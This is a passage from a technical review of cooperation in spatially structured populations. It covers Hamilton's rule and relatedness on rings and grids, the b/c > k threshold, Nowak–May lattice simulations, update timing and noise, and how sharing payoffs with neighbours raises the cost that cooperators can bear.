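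The threshold depends on how relatedness changes between the recipient and the recipient's rivals. It does not depend on how closely neighbours are related, because the gap δ cancels.

Taylor, Day and Wild tested their formula in simulations of 6 to 20 individuals, each with three neighbours, running each setting 10,000 times. Cooperating reduced an individual's fecundity by a tenth of the baseline, a much larger effect than the theory assumes. The formula still accurately predicted the conditions under which a lone cooperator would do better than chance.

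The same accounting explains the earlier results for rules in which payoffs affect survival. Taylor (2010), in *Birth–death symmetry in the evolution of a social trait*, shows that helping a neighbour survive under birth–death updating is equivalent to helping it reproduce under death–birth updating, and vice versa. Under death–birth updating, young can settle only where a resident has died. Feeding a neighbour so that it has more young can be worthwhile, because the individuals that lose out live up to two steps away from it. Protecting it from death cannot, because those that lose out are its immediate neighbours, including the helper, who would otherwise have had a chance to fill its place.

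### A ring of twenty individuals

A ring is small enough for us to follow every effect separately. *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network* (Grafen, 2007) does this for individuals with one neighbour on each side. A cooperator gives each neighbour b and loses c each time.

With death–birth updating, two individuals compete for each vacant site. If one has a small fitness advantage x over a baseline of 1, its chance of winning rises from one half by about x/4. The cooperator has a disadvantage of 2c when it competes for the site on its left or right, so its chance of winning each site falls by c/2. Its rivals for those sites live two steps away, and each rival's chance of winning rises by c/2.

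A neighbour that receives an extra b also competes for two sites. At the site on its far side, it gains b/4 at the expense of an individual three steps from the cooperator. At the cooperator's own site, its rival is the cooperator's other neighbour, which has received the same b, so the help gives neither an advantage.

The next step is to weight these effects by relatedness. On a ring of N individuals, Grafen finds that relatedness at a distance of d steps is

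1 − 6d(N − d)/(N² − 1).

For N = 20, the denominator is 399. The effects in the table are totals over a period in which each site falls vacant once on average.

| Distance from the cooperator | Effect on each individual | Relatedness | Contribution, both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −c | 1 | −c |
| 1 | +b/4 | 285/399 = 15/21 = 0.714 | +0.357b |
| 2 | +c/2 | 183/399 = 0.459 | +0.459c |
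| 3 | −b/4 | 93/399 = 0.233 | −0.117b |

The contributions add up to 0.241b − 0.541c, which is positive when b/c is above 2.25. Putting the relatedness of adjacent individuals, 15/21, straight into Hamilton's rule would give a threshold of only 1.4. This treats the payments b and c as if they were changes in the number of descendants, and leaves out the rivals who lose when a neighbour gains.

The birth–death case confirms the general formula. Grafen finds an effect of −b − 2c on the cooperator, b + c on each neighbour and −b/2 on each individual two steps away. Weighted by the same relatednesses, these effects add up to −12(b + 19c)/399, which is proportional to −b − c(N − 1) for N = 20.

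The shortcut becomes less accurate as the ring grows. Relatedness between adjacent individuals approaches 1, so under the shortcut almost any benefit above the cost would be enough, but the true threshold for b/c approaches 2. Grafen traces the factor of 2 to the cooperator's own site. Half of the contests in which a neighbour could use its extra fitness are for that site, and in those contests the winner and the loser are equally related to the cooperator.

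The same happens on square grids. Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, calculated relatedness for populations of several sizes in which individuals die one at a time. The table lists some of their values next to the exact death–birth thresholds.

| Structure | Relatedness of adjacent individuals | b/c needed if competition is ignored | b/c actually needed |
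|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 64 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 2.07 |
| Ring of 576 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Four-neighbour grid, 8 by 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Four-neighbour grid, 24 by 24 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Relatedness is more than 50% higher on the larger grid than on the smaller one, but the threshold is only about 10% lower. The threshold falls because of the change in population size, not because relatedness is higher.

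### Is 1/k a measure of relatedness?

When Ohtsuki and colleagues published the rule b/c > k, they noted its "beautiful similarity" to Hamilton's rule, b/c > 1/ρ. They suggested that the number of neighbours is an inverse measure of social relatedness, as they meant by their remark about friends and fate. Two replies appeared the following year.

Grafen replied that the ring contradicts this reading. Relatedness between adjacent individuals on a large ring is close to 1, not 1/2, and the factor of 2 comes from where competition occurs, not from similarity or dependence between neighbours. He also pointed out that the suggestion ignores birth–death updating, which seems to be the strongest objection. Under birth–death updating, an individual has just as few neighbours and, without selection, is just as closely related to them, but no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

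Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter (2007), in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*, used a more general model, in which groups of any size live at each site and offspring disperse in any symmetrical pattern. Helping the occupants of a site counts in the helper's favour only if the chance that the helper's offspring disperse there is more than 2 divided by the number of sites. With one individual at each site and dispersal only to neighbours, the condition for helping to evolve reduces to b/c > k in a large population. If an individual's offspring can also take over its own site, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2, which is the threshold for imitation. They concluded that the graph models did not show a new route to cooperation. Strategies spread locally, so neighbours are kin and kin selection is already at work. They also warned against labelling three quantities in a model as relatedness,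 benefit and cost and assuming that Hamilton's rule will hold for them.

1/k can nevertheless be seen as a relatedness. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule gives the right answer when relatedness is measured against local competitors rather than the whole population. Grafen and Archetti do this by subtracting the average relatedness of the losers from that of the winner. For death–birth updating in a large population, the result is δ/k for a neighbour and δ for the cooperator itself, so a neighbour is worth 1/k as much. On the ring of twenty, the corresponding figure is 0.444, whose reciprocal is 2.25. Under birth–death updating, the same measure correctly gives zero for a neighbour.

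Ohtsuki and colleagues identified the correct threshold and were right that something like Hamilton's rule underlies it, but they were wrong to explain it in terms of friends with a shared fate. In a large population, 1/k is the chance that a neighbour's next offspring will land on the cooperator's site. It enters the rule because it determines who loses when the neighbour gains.

The critics' claim that kin selection explains the graph results also has limits. Their proofs cover highly symmetric graphs, while Ohtsuki and colleagues also tested the rule on irregular networks. Like the rule itself, the proofs hold only for weak selection. Grafen himself thought the ring model too specialised to have much biological significance, since the factor of 2 depends on its details.

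### What breaks the cancellation

Taylor's model of annual plants and the death–birth process can use the same lattice. In both, help increases reproduction, and the resulting competition reaches individuals up to two steps from the recipient. But this competition cancels the gain from helping neighbours completely in Taylor's model and only partly in the death–birth process. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the difference to overlapping generations. When individuals die one at a time, a newborn grows up next to its living parent, whereas when everyone dies at once, another individual's offspring may have taken the parent's site.

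Parental survival therefore concentrates kinship among close neighbours. On a 16-by-16 grid with eight neighbours, Grafen and Archetti find a relatedness of 0.37 between the closest neighbours when individuals die one at a time and 0.18 when they all die together. In the annual population, where all die together, relatedness to the recipient equals average relatedness to the individuals two steps beyond it, who bear the losses. When individuals die one at a time, it equals average relatedness to those one step beyond the recipient. Rivals two steps beyond are then less closely related, so selection can favour helping neighbours. Between the two extremes, the advantage of helping grows with the share of individuals that survive each round. Selection can also favour help in annual populations if its competitive effects spread further, for example to individuals four steps away.

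Empty sites can also reduce competition between relatives. Taylor calls an environment elastic if additional offspring can occupy places that would otherwise have stayed empty. These offspring displace fewer relatives, so competition cancels only part of the benefit of helping. The lattice model of van Baalen and Rand, in which rare cooperators can spread, has empty sites of this kind. Relatedness in that model depends on how individuals are born, move and die, so it is not a fixed genetic quantity. Taylor cautions that every place eventually fills up and stops being elastic, so altruists have to keep reaching new places with room to grow. The usual spatial prisoner's dilemma has no elasticity because every site is always occupied.

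Offspring can also avoid displacing relatives by leaving when their birthplace is crowded. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, studied this on patches with n breeders whose young help one another before they disperse. Because helping comes first, some altruism can evolve even if all the young later leave. Two young on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n, and selection favours helping when c/b is below 1/n. This limit is the same for any fixed probability of leaving, which is Taylor's cancellation again.

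The limit rises if the young are more likely to leave crowded patches. Kanwal and Gardner show that selection favours leaving the same number of young in every patch while the rest move away. The extra young who survive thanks to altruism then leave, so they do not compete with the relatives who stay behind. The remaining drawback is that some die on the way. In this model, the riskier it is to move, the fewer young leave, and the more altruism selection favours. The figures below follow from their formulas for patches of five breeders.

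| Chance of dying while moving | Share of young that leave | Highest c/b if departure depends on crowding | Highest c/b if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.51 | 0.20 |

This restores the pattern Hamilton predicted, in which individuals help most where they move least. Kanwal and Gardner confirmed it with simulations in which both altruism and dispersal could evolve. They ran 25 combinations of patch size and risk, each with 50,000 breeders over 20,000 generations.

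In sexual species, the cancellation also requires males and females, or pollen and seeds, to disperse in the same way. Otherwise, the benefit to a neighbour can count for or against the helper. In one of Taylor's examples, where only pollen travels, the benefit to an adjacent plant counts in the helper's favour if nearly all the pollen leaves its home site, but against the helper if nearly all of it stays. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011) argue in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* that even in the patch model, the cancellation is exact only if each patch's effective size equals the number of breeders on it. The effective size is the number of equally successful breeders that would produce the same relatedness. In nature it is usually smaller than the actual number, and altruism can then evolve, more easily when individuals move less.

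Individuals who can recognise their kin avoid most of the problem of local competition. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, point out that siblings who compete only with one another gain nothing by helping one another, but that most animals compete with siblings and non-siblings alike for most of their lives. An animal that seeks out siblings to help therefore benefits individuals who are more closely related to it than its average competitor is. Cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma cannot choose whom to help, so they help every neighbour, including defectors.

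## Simulations of players who keep their own payoffs

The exact thresholds hold only when payoffs slightly influence who copies whom. When players respond strongly to payoffs, researchers have to compare earnings along the borders between cooperators and defectors, or simulate the whole grid. If every player copies its highest-earning neighbour, clusters of cooperators on a four-neighbour grid can grow until the cost reaches 25 per cent of the benefit. If players instead compare themselves with one random neighbour and sometimes copy one who earned less, the limit can fall to about 2 per cent of the benefit.

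### Nowak and May's model

Nowak and May's 1992 simulations used a game that differs slightly from the donation game. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T > 1 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player plays against its eight neighbours and itself and adds up the nine payoffs. It then adopts the strategy of the highest earner among those nine players. All players update at the same time. Nothing in these rules is random, so T and the starting arrangement determine everything that follows.

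We can find the important values of T by counting. Take a large square block of defectors surrounded by cooperators. The defector at a corner of the block has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. The cooperator diagonally outside that corner has neighbours further out who meet no defectors and earn 9. It therefore switches to defection only if 5T exceeds 9, or T exceeds 1.8.

In a two-by-two cluster of cooperators among defectors, each cooperator earns 4, from its three partners and itself. A defector next to the cluster touches at most two cooperators and earns at most 2T, so the cluster grows if T is below 2. The limit is the same on a long straight front, where cooperators earn 6 and the defectors facing them earn 3T.

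Between 1.8 and 2, blocks of both types can therefore grow. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, simulated the model from random starting arrangements on grids of up to 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Just below 1.8, cooperators made up roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the population and formed a web that hardly changed. Just above 1.8, clusters of both types moved, grew and collided, and the cooperators' share dropped to about 30 per cent. That share is close to the 12 ln 2 − 8, or 0.318, that Nowak and May found for the symmetrical patterns that grow from a single defector.

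The range of T in which both cooperators and defectors can expand is wider when players also play against themselves. In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) repeats the counts without self-play. A defector at a corner then expands only if 5T exceeds 8, and cooperators on a straight front expand only if 5 exceeds 3T, so both types expand only when T is between 1.6 and 1.67. The share of cooperators is again about 30 per cent.

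These values of T do not convert to a cost-to-benefit ratio. In the donation game, with the payoff for mutual cooperation set to 1, T is 1 + r, and a cooperator loses r whenever it meets a defector. In Nowak and May's game the cooperator loses nothing, so a T of 2 is not equivalent to a net ratio of 1, or a c/b of one half. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that a very small loss leaves the overall behaviour unchanged, but in the donation game the loss is as large as the gain from defecting, and the window disappears. With eight neighbours and self-play, a straight front of cooperators advances if 6b − 9c exceeds 3b, so c/b must be below 1/3. The corner of a block of defectors advances if 5b exceeds 9b − 9c, so c/b must be above 4/9, and no cost meets both conditions.

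### Updating all at once or one at a time

Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that few natural or social systems have a clock that makes everyone act at the same moment. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, starting with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. Updating all players together produced the same intricate pattern that Nowak and May had found. When players updated one at a time in random order, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations.

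The order of updating matters so much at these values of T because it changes the payoffs along a front between the two types. If T is 1.9 and the front is long and straight, cooperators on it earn 6 and defectors earn 5.7. If all the defectors on the front switch together, it moves forward and stays straight. If only one switches, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 7.6, while the best-paid cooperator nearby earns 7, so the new cooperator switches back at its next turn. Straight fronts therefore stall, but defecting blocks still grow at their corners, because a defector there earns 5T, or 9.5, and no cooperator can earn more than 9.

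Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators and defectors can also coexist when players update one at a time or when copying is partly random, although at other values of T. Nowak's later chapter gives an example in which players update in random order, have eight neighbours and do not play against themselves. A three-by-three cluster of cooperators then invades a population of defectors at T = 1.59, just below the 1.6 at which the corners of defecting blocks begin to grow.

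Both sides were right about the cases they studied. Huberman and Glance showed that the shifting patterns, and coexistence for T between 1.8 and 2, depend on simultaneous updating, but their result does not extend to lower values of T. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, compared the two kinds of timing over a wide range of games and found that timing made almost no difference. However, he varied the payoffs in steps of 0.2, the full width of the disputed range, so his comparison would barely show an effect confined to that range.

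### Fronts and corners in the donation game

In the donation game with four neighbours, a straight front favours cooperators if c/b is below one half. At the corner of a square cluster, a cooperator has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b − 4c, while a defector next to it earns b. The cooperator therefore earns more only if c/b is below one quarter. Hauert finds that with copy-the-best updating, cooperators who start as 20 per cent of the population do well up to roughly this limit.

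The rule b/c > k for death–birth updating also gives a limit of one quarter. Under that updating, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than its rival, and a cooperator at a corner has exactly one more.

One simulation in Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein's *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* shows what happens below the corner limit. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 0.5, so c/b is 1/6, plus a constant 0.5 that does not affect who copies whom. The simulation started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors on a 40-by-40 grid, and everyone copied the best. At first, cooperators survived only in a few small clusters. These then expanded until cooperators were in the majority, and the pattern became almost static.

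Cooperators can also survive when c/b is above one quarter, though they don't spread. Hauert notes that clusters with only diagonal borders are stable in this range. The smallest is a plus sign of five cooperators. With b = 3 and c = 1, its centre earns 8 and its four arms earn −1 each, while the defectors between the arms earn 6. Each arm keeps cooperating because it copies the centre, its highest-earning neighbour. The cluster lasts as long as 4b − 4c exceeds 2b, which again means a c/b below one half.

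### Why random copying favours defectors

The plus sign survives only because its arms always copy their highest-earning neighbour. Under pairwise imitation, an arm compares itself with one neighbour at random, and three of its four neighbours are defectors that earn more than it does. Cooperators on the border must then earn more than the neighbours they are compared with, and the table shows that they rarely do once a front is uneven.

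| Place on the border | Cooperator earns | Neighbouring defector earns | Cooperator is ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight front | 3b − 4c | b | c/b < 1/2 |
| Corner of a square cluster | 2b − 4c | b | c/b < 1/4 |
| Diagonal front, or a step in a straight one | 2b − 4c | 2b | never |
| Lone cooperator ahead of a straight front | b − 4c | 2b at its sides, b in front | never |
| Lone defector inside a front of cooperators | 2b − 4c at its sides, 3b − 4c behind | 3b | never |

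Random copying constantly creates irregularities of this kind. Players update in random order, so fronts advance in some places before others, and mistakes occasionally put a defector among cooperators. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns more than any of them, while a cooperator that advances alone earns less than every defector it touches. Nowak describes how irregular borders favour defectors in the same way under random updating in general.

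The table alone cannot give the threshold, because the threshold also depends on how often each arrangement occurs. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, estimated it with pair approximation, the method behind the original derivation of b/c > k. They got a net ratio of 0.29, or a c/b of 0.22, roughly ten times the value in their simulations. Twenty years later, they tracked squares of four players instead. This method predicts that cooperators drop abruptly from 21 per cent of the population to zero at a c/b of 0.0039, which is far too low.

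### The threshold and the level of noise

The simulations use the copying rule with noise K that György Szabó and Tőke introduced in 1998. At K = 0.1 and b = 1, Hauert and Szabó report that cooperators die out when c/b exceeds 0.021105 ± 0.000002. With a benefit of 100, cooperators can therefore survive only if the cost is below about 2.

Their 2005 paper gives an almost identical figure, 0.02112, but that is the net ratio c/(b − c), which corresponds to c/b = 0.0207. The noise also differs slightly, because the earlier paper measures K relative to b − c and the later one relative to b.

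The share of cooperators falls faster as the cost approaches the threshold. Close to the threshold, the share is proportional to the remaining distance raised to the power 0.58, so halving the distance reduces the share by about a third, and cutting it to a tenth leaves about a quarter of the cooperators. Physicists call this pattern directed percolation, and it also describes how an epidemic dies out when infection spreads only between neighbours. In both cases, something that has disappeared from an area can return only from an adjacent one.

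Fluctuations also become larger and last longer close to the threshold, so measuring the threshold takes very large grids and long runs. Hauert and Szabó kept a list of the players with the rarer strategy and updated only these players and their neighbours, which allowed runs of more than ten million rounds.

Hauert and Szabó find that the highest tolerable cost peaks when K is about 0.3 and falls towards zero at both extremes of K. The figures below, from the copying formula with b = 1 and c = 0.02, suggest why. At a step in the front, the defector is ahead by only 0.08, and at a corner the cooperator is ahead by 0.92.

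| Noise K | Chance that the cooperator at a step copies the defector | Chance that the defector at a corner copies the cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

With almost no noise, defectors win nearly every contest in which both players have the same number of cooperating neighbours, however small the cost of cooperating. With moderate noise, cooperators win about half of these contests, and they still win most of the contests in which they have more cooperating neighbours. With a lot of noise, having more cooperating neighbours hardly helps.

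The four-neighbour grid helps defectors survive too. Hauert and Szabó also made the cost negative, so that cooperating benefits the cooperator itself and defecting harms both sides. At K = 0.1, some defectors survived until c/b fell to −0.069. Near this value, a lone defector earns 4 and each of its cooperating neighbours earns about 3.3, so a neighbour soon copies it. The two defectors then earn 3 each, less than the cooperators around them, and one of them switches back. Cooperators and defectors therefore coexist over a wider range of negative costs than of positive ones.

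### Why the limit is so far below one quarter

At K = 0.1, the threshold is 0.021, about a twelfth of the 0.25 under death–birth updating in a large population. The two cases differ in both update rule and strength of selection, and their effects are easiest to see separately.

Under weak selection, replacing death–birth updating with pairwise imitation lowers the limit from 0.25 to zero, since players then compete directly with the neighbours they help. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations, the limit likewise approaches zero as noise drowns out payoffs. Strengthening selection from there raises the limit, to 0.021 at K = 0.1. When the two changes are made in this order, the update rule therefore accounts for the whole drop, and stronger selection recovers a small part of it. The limit returns to zero as noise vanishes.

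The size of each effect might be different if one strengthened selection first and then changed the rule. Hauert provides some evidence on this, since one of his rules lets players keep their own strategy or take a neighbour's in proportion to payoffs. Under weak selection, the limit on c/b for that rule is 1/6. In his simulations, which use much stronger selection, cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma. But he varied payoffs in steps of 0.2, so the mildest prisoner's dilemma he tested has a net ratio of 0.2, which is a c/b of exactly 1/6. The simulations therefore don't show whether cooperators would survive at a lower c/b.

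The two figures are also based on different standards, since 0.25 concerns a lone cooperator's chance of taking over and 0.021 concerns whether cooperators survive in a mixed population.

### Competing with diagonal neighbours

Hauert and Szabó's second design separates the players one helps from the players one competes with. Everyone still plays against the four nearest neighbours but copies only the four diagonal ones. On a grid coloured like a checkerboard, players on black squares can help only players on white squares and compete only with others on black. A cooperator never directly helps a rival, although it helps players who may help its rivals.

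At K = 0.5, cooperators survive up to a c/b of 0.0406. This is nearly twice the limit in the standard design at K = 0.1, but the noise is five times as high, so the comparison does not show that competing with diagonal neighbours helps cooperators. The result does show how much strong selection can change the outcome, since under weak selection and death–birth updating, cooperation is never favoured when the two neighbourhoods have no members in common.

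In this design, the two colours stop behaving alike when c/b falls below 0.0074. Cooperators become more common on one colour, and players on the other earn more by exploiting them. Chance and the starting arrangement determine which colour is exploited. At still lower costs, cooperation repeatedly collapses over large areas and slowly recovers. Below 0.0018, the population usually ends with all the players on one colour cooperating and all those on the other defecting.

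This outcome is possible because payoffs lose most of their influence once all players of one colour use the same strategy. Each black player receives nothing if every white player defects and 4b if they all cooperate. Either way, a black defector is ahead of a black cooperator by only 4c. This advantage is very small at such low costs, so the strategy already more common on black will probably take over, and by then it is usually the opposite of the strategy on white.

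### Other grids and other rules

When selection is strong, the number of neighbours does not predict the threshold well. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, compared several grids using pairwise imitation and a public goods game, in which a player's payoff comes from a pool shared with its neighbours. A cooperator gets back part of its own contribution. Subtracting this part from its cost gives the same payoff differences as in a donation game, so the results convert to c/b. The table gives the limits at very low noise.

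| Grid | Neighbours | Neighbours that two adjacent players share | Highest c/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, four neighbours | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Kagome (triangles and hexagons) | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Triangular | 6 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 8 | 2 or 4 | 1/8 |

The limits on the last three grids equal 1/k, but for a different reason than under the death–birth rule. With so little noise, the higher earner almost always wins. As long as b exceeds kc, a cooperator beats a neighbouring defector whenever it has at least one more cooperating neighbour, and loses if they have equally many. The exact cost therefore makes no difference while it stays below b/k. On the kagome, triangular and eight-neighbour grids, cooperators win often enough for their clusters to keep growing even as defectors invade them. On the four-neighbour square grid, Flores and colleagues find that defectors invade more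 often than cooperators expand, and cooperators die out.

Adjacent players have neighbours in common on the kagome grid but not on the four-neighbour square grid. These shared neighbours make no difference to the weak-selection formula, but in these simulations they raise the limit from zero to one quarter. They also change the effect of noise. According to Hauert and Szabó, the triangular and eight-neighbour grids have no best intermediate noise level, and neither do models in which players also play against themselves.

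Structural features other than shared neighbours can also help cooperators. Hauert and Szabó (2005) connected each player to four others chosen at random from the whole population. Such networks have very few triangles, yet cooperators survived at clearly higher costs than on the square grid. Rewiring just 3 per cent of the links on a square grid gave results between the two. The long-distance links therefore helped cooperators, although one would naturally expect them to break up clusters and do harm.

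How players accumulate payoffs can matter as much as the grid. *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation* (Gelimson, Cremer and Frey, 2013) argues that organisms gather resources many times before they reproduce. In its model, an individual's fitness depends on its average payoff over its life, and neighbours of the opposite type replace it at a rate that depends on the neighbours' fitness. Cooperators took over below a c/b of 0.163 on the four-neighbour grid and 0.347 on a line, and defectors took over above these values. Gelimson and colleagues saw no lasting mixture of the two.

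Memory helps cooperators because one that has spent most of its life inside a cluster still has a high average payoff when the border reaches it, while a defector from deep inside its own territory has a low one. On a line, cooperators died out at every cost of cooperation tested when only the latest interaction counted.

These limits apply to individuals that never move. Gelimson and colleagues also let neighbours swap places at random, which blurs the borders of clusters by mixing defectors in among cooperators. Even a couple of swaps per lifetime sharply lowered the highest cost at which cooperation could survive.

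## Simulations of players who share payoffs with neighbours

On a four-neighbour grid, defectors out-earn cooperators at most places where the border between them is uneven, and random copying keeps it uneven. Sharing payoffs can reverse this advantage. In Wu and Yang's simulations, if nobody shares, cooperators die out once cooperating costs more than about 9 per cent of the benefit. If all players give 60 per cent of their payoffs to their neighbours, many still cooperate when cooperating costs half the benefit.

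### Dividing up the payoffs

Each player first plays the donation game with its four neighbours and adds up the results to get a total, U. It keeps a fraction 1 − α of this total and divides the rest equally among its neighbours, so each of them receives α/4 of it. The neighbours do the same, and the player ends up with

G = (1 − α)U + (α/4)(U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + U₄),

where U₁ to U₄ are the neighbours' totals. Defectors receive as large a share as cooperators, and nobody can opt out. Players also share losses, since a cooperator with too few cooperating neighbours has a negative total. The average payoff in the population stays the same.

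A player's final payoff depends on the strategies of all 12 players within two steps of it, because each neighbour's total depends on whom that neighbour plays with. Wu and Yang point out that changing the payoffs of the two-player game therefore cannot reproduce the effect of sharing.

After sharing, each player compares its final payoff with that of one randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour has more, the player copies it with a probability equal to the difference divided by 4(b + c), the largest difference possible without sharing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player has a 1/8 chance of copying a neighbour that is ahead by 2. A player never copies a neighbour that has less. All players update at the same time.

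The simulations used a grid of 256 by 256 players, and each player started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Wu and Yang discarded the early part of each run, measured the share of cooperators over 100,000 rounds and averaged the results of 50 runs.

### How much cost cooperators can bear

| Fraction shared, α | Result | Net ratio r | Cost-to-benefit ratio c/b |
|---|---|---|---|
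| 0 | Cooperators die out above | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | Cooperators die out above | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | Cooperators die out above | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | Considerable cooperation remains at | 1 | 0.5 |
| More than 0.7 | Cooperators take over at every value up to | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows stop at r = 1 because Wu and Yang did not examine larger values, at which cooperating costs more than half the benefit. Cooperators may well survive at some of these values when α is 0.6 or higher, but the study gives no upper limit.

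Sharing payoffs can also eliminate defectors. When α is large, there is a second, lower threshold for r, below which everyone cooperates. This threshold rises with α.

Above α = 0.7, cooperation is no longer a sacrifice at these costs, which helps explain why cooperators succeed completely there. With b = 2, c = 1 and α = 0.7, a player who helps a neighbour bears only 0.3 of the cost, because its neighbours bear the rest, and gets back 0.35 as its share of the benefit.

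Without sharing, the threshold is a c/b of 0.09, more than four times the 0.021 that Hauert and Szabó found at low noise. The copying rule probably explains much of this difference. At a step in the border, a defector's payoff exceeds that of the cooperator beside it by only four times the cost. With b = 1 and c = 0.02, the cooperator copies that defector with a probability of 0.69 under Hauert and Szabó's rule but only 0.02 under Wu and Yang's. We therefore have to compare results within the same model to measure the effect of sharing.

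About 56 per cent of players cooperate at r = 0.038 if nobody shares payoffs, and the same proportion cooperate at r = 0.65 if everyone shares half. These values of r correspond to c/b = 0.037 and 0.39, so sharing half lets this level of cooperation survive at more than ten times the cost relative to the benefit.

### Why sharing helps clusters

The effect is easiest to see at the border between cooperators and defectors. The table compares the final payoffs of adjacent players when b = 3 and c = 1.

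| Place on the border | No sharing: cooperator | No sharing: defector | Half shared: cooperator | Half shared: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight front | 5 | 3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Corner of a large square cluster of cooperators | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Diagonal front | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Lone defector among cooperators | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8.5 |

When players share half of their payoffs with their neighbours, a cooperator on a diagonal front ends up with more than the defector facing it, which never happens there without sharing. The cooperator has two cooperators behind it that each earn 8 and give it an eighth of that. The defector also gives away half of its payoff, but the two defectors behind it earn nothing and have nothing to give back.

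A lone defector surrounded by cooperators still has a higher payoff than they do, but the difference is 1.5 instead of 7. The probability that a cooperator copies the defector when it compares payoffs with it falls from 0.44 to 0.09.

Wu and Yang give a similar explanation for their results, that neighbouring cooperators help one another succeed while neighbouring defectors undermine one another. To test this, they measured cluster sizes in 200 runs of each of the two populations where 56 per cent of players cooperated. With half of payoffs shared, cooperators formed much larger clusters, with a much clearer typical size. The clusters weren't larger simply because there were more cooperators, since the proportion was the same in both populations. However, the two populations had very different costs, so sharing may not be the only reason for the difference.

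### Comparison with the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. If both shovel, they share the work and each earns b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver earns b − c and the other earns b. If neither shovels, both earn nothing. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. As Doebeli and Hauert explain, cooperators and defectors can then coexist even in a well-mixed population, where the share of cooperators settles at 1 − c/(2b − c).

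Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that a lattice helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but tends to reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game, even though the snowdrift game is more favourable to cooperators (summarised in Hauert 2004, *Cooperation in structured populations*). The online tutorial EvoLudo relates this to the shape of the cooperators' clusters. In the snowdrift game, the best choice is the opposite of what one's neighbours do, so cooperators form thin, branching filaments instead of compact blocks. If the cost of cooperating is high enough, they die out on the lattice, although some would survive in a well-mixed population.

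The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reports that, under two update rules, spatial structure promotes cooperation in both games when the temptation to defect is low and inhibits it when the temptation is high.

Wu and Yang added sharing to the snowdrift game, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of c/(2b − c). Without sharing, the grid had fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population would, as Hauert and Doebeli had found. At a ratio of 0.35, the grid had 57 per cent cooperators, compared with 65 per cent in a well-mixed population. When players shared half of their payoffs and the ratio was 0.65, the grid had 55 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in a well-mixed population without sharing. Wu and Yang conclude that spatial structure favours cooperation in the snowdrift game when players share enough. But the increase could come from sharing alone, because they did not compare the grid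 with a well-mixed population that also shares.

They then compared the two games with half of all payoffs shared. The snowdrift game had more cooperators at low and high ratios, as one would expect, but fewer at intermediate ratios, even though its payoffs are more favourable to cooperators. If the ratios are equal and mutual cooperation pays 1 in both games, the only difference is that a cooperator earns 1 more against a defector in the snowdrift game.

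But Wu and Yang define the ratio differently for each game, so at any given ratio, c/b is exactly twice as high in the snowdrift game. At 0.65, for example, the cost is 39 per cent of the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma and 79 per cent in the snowdrift game. The finding that cooperation is sometimes easier to establish in the prisoner's dilemma therefore applies to games with the same ratio, and does not show that cooperators can bear a higher cost in that game.

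Wu and Yang attribute the result to the shape of the clusters. A compact block has fewer links to defectors than a filament with the same number of cooperators. For example, a three-by-three block has 12 links to the outside, while a straight line of nine players has 20. Cooperators in compact blocks therefore lose less of their payoff to defectors and benefit more from sharing. In the snowdrift game, sharing changed the distribution of cluster sizes much less. *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011), which counts the payoffs of a player's neighbourhood towards that player's fitness, also reports a weaker effect in the snowdrift game and gives a similar explanation.

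### Other networks and update rules

Wu and Yang repeated the simulations on a random network, in which each of 65,536 players has four neighbours chosen from the whole population. They also let players update one at a time, and tried a copying rule like Hauert and Szabó's with noise of 0.25. These checks confirm the general pattern but not the exact thresholds. In every case, sharing greatly increased cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma had more cooperators than the snowdrift game at some ratios.

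*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) compares lattices with well-mixed populations and with random networks in which players have the same number of neighbours. The comparison with random networks is the most useful for judging the role of space, because it separates the effect of having a few fixed partners from the effect of the grid's layout. Sharing payoffs also helps cooperation on random networks, so the grid's layout is not essential to this benefit.

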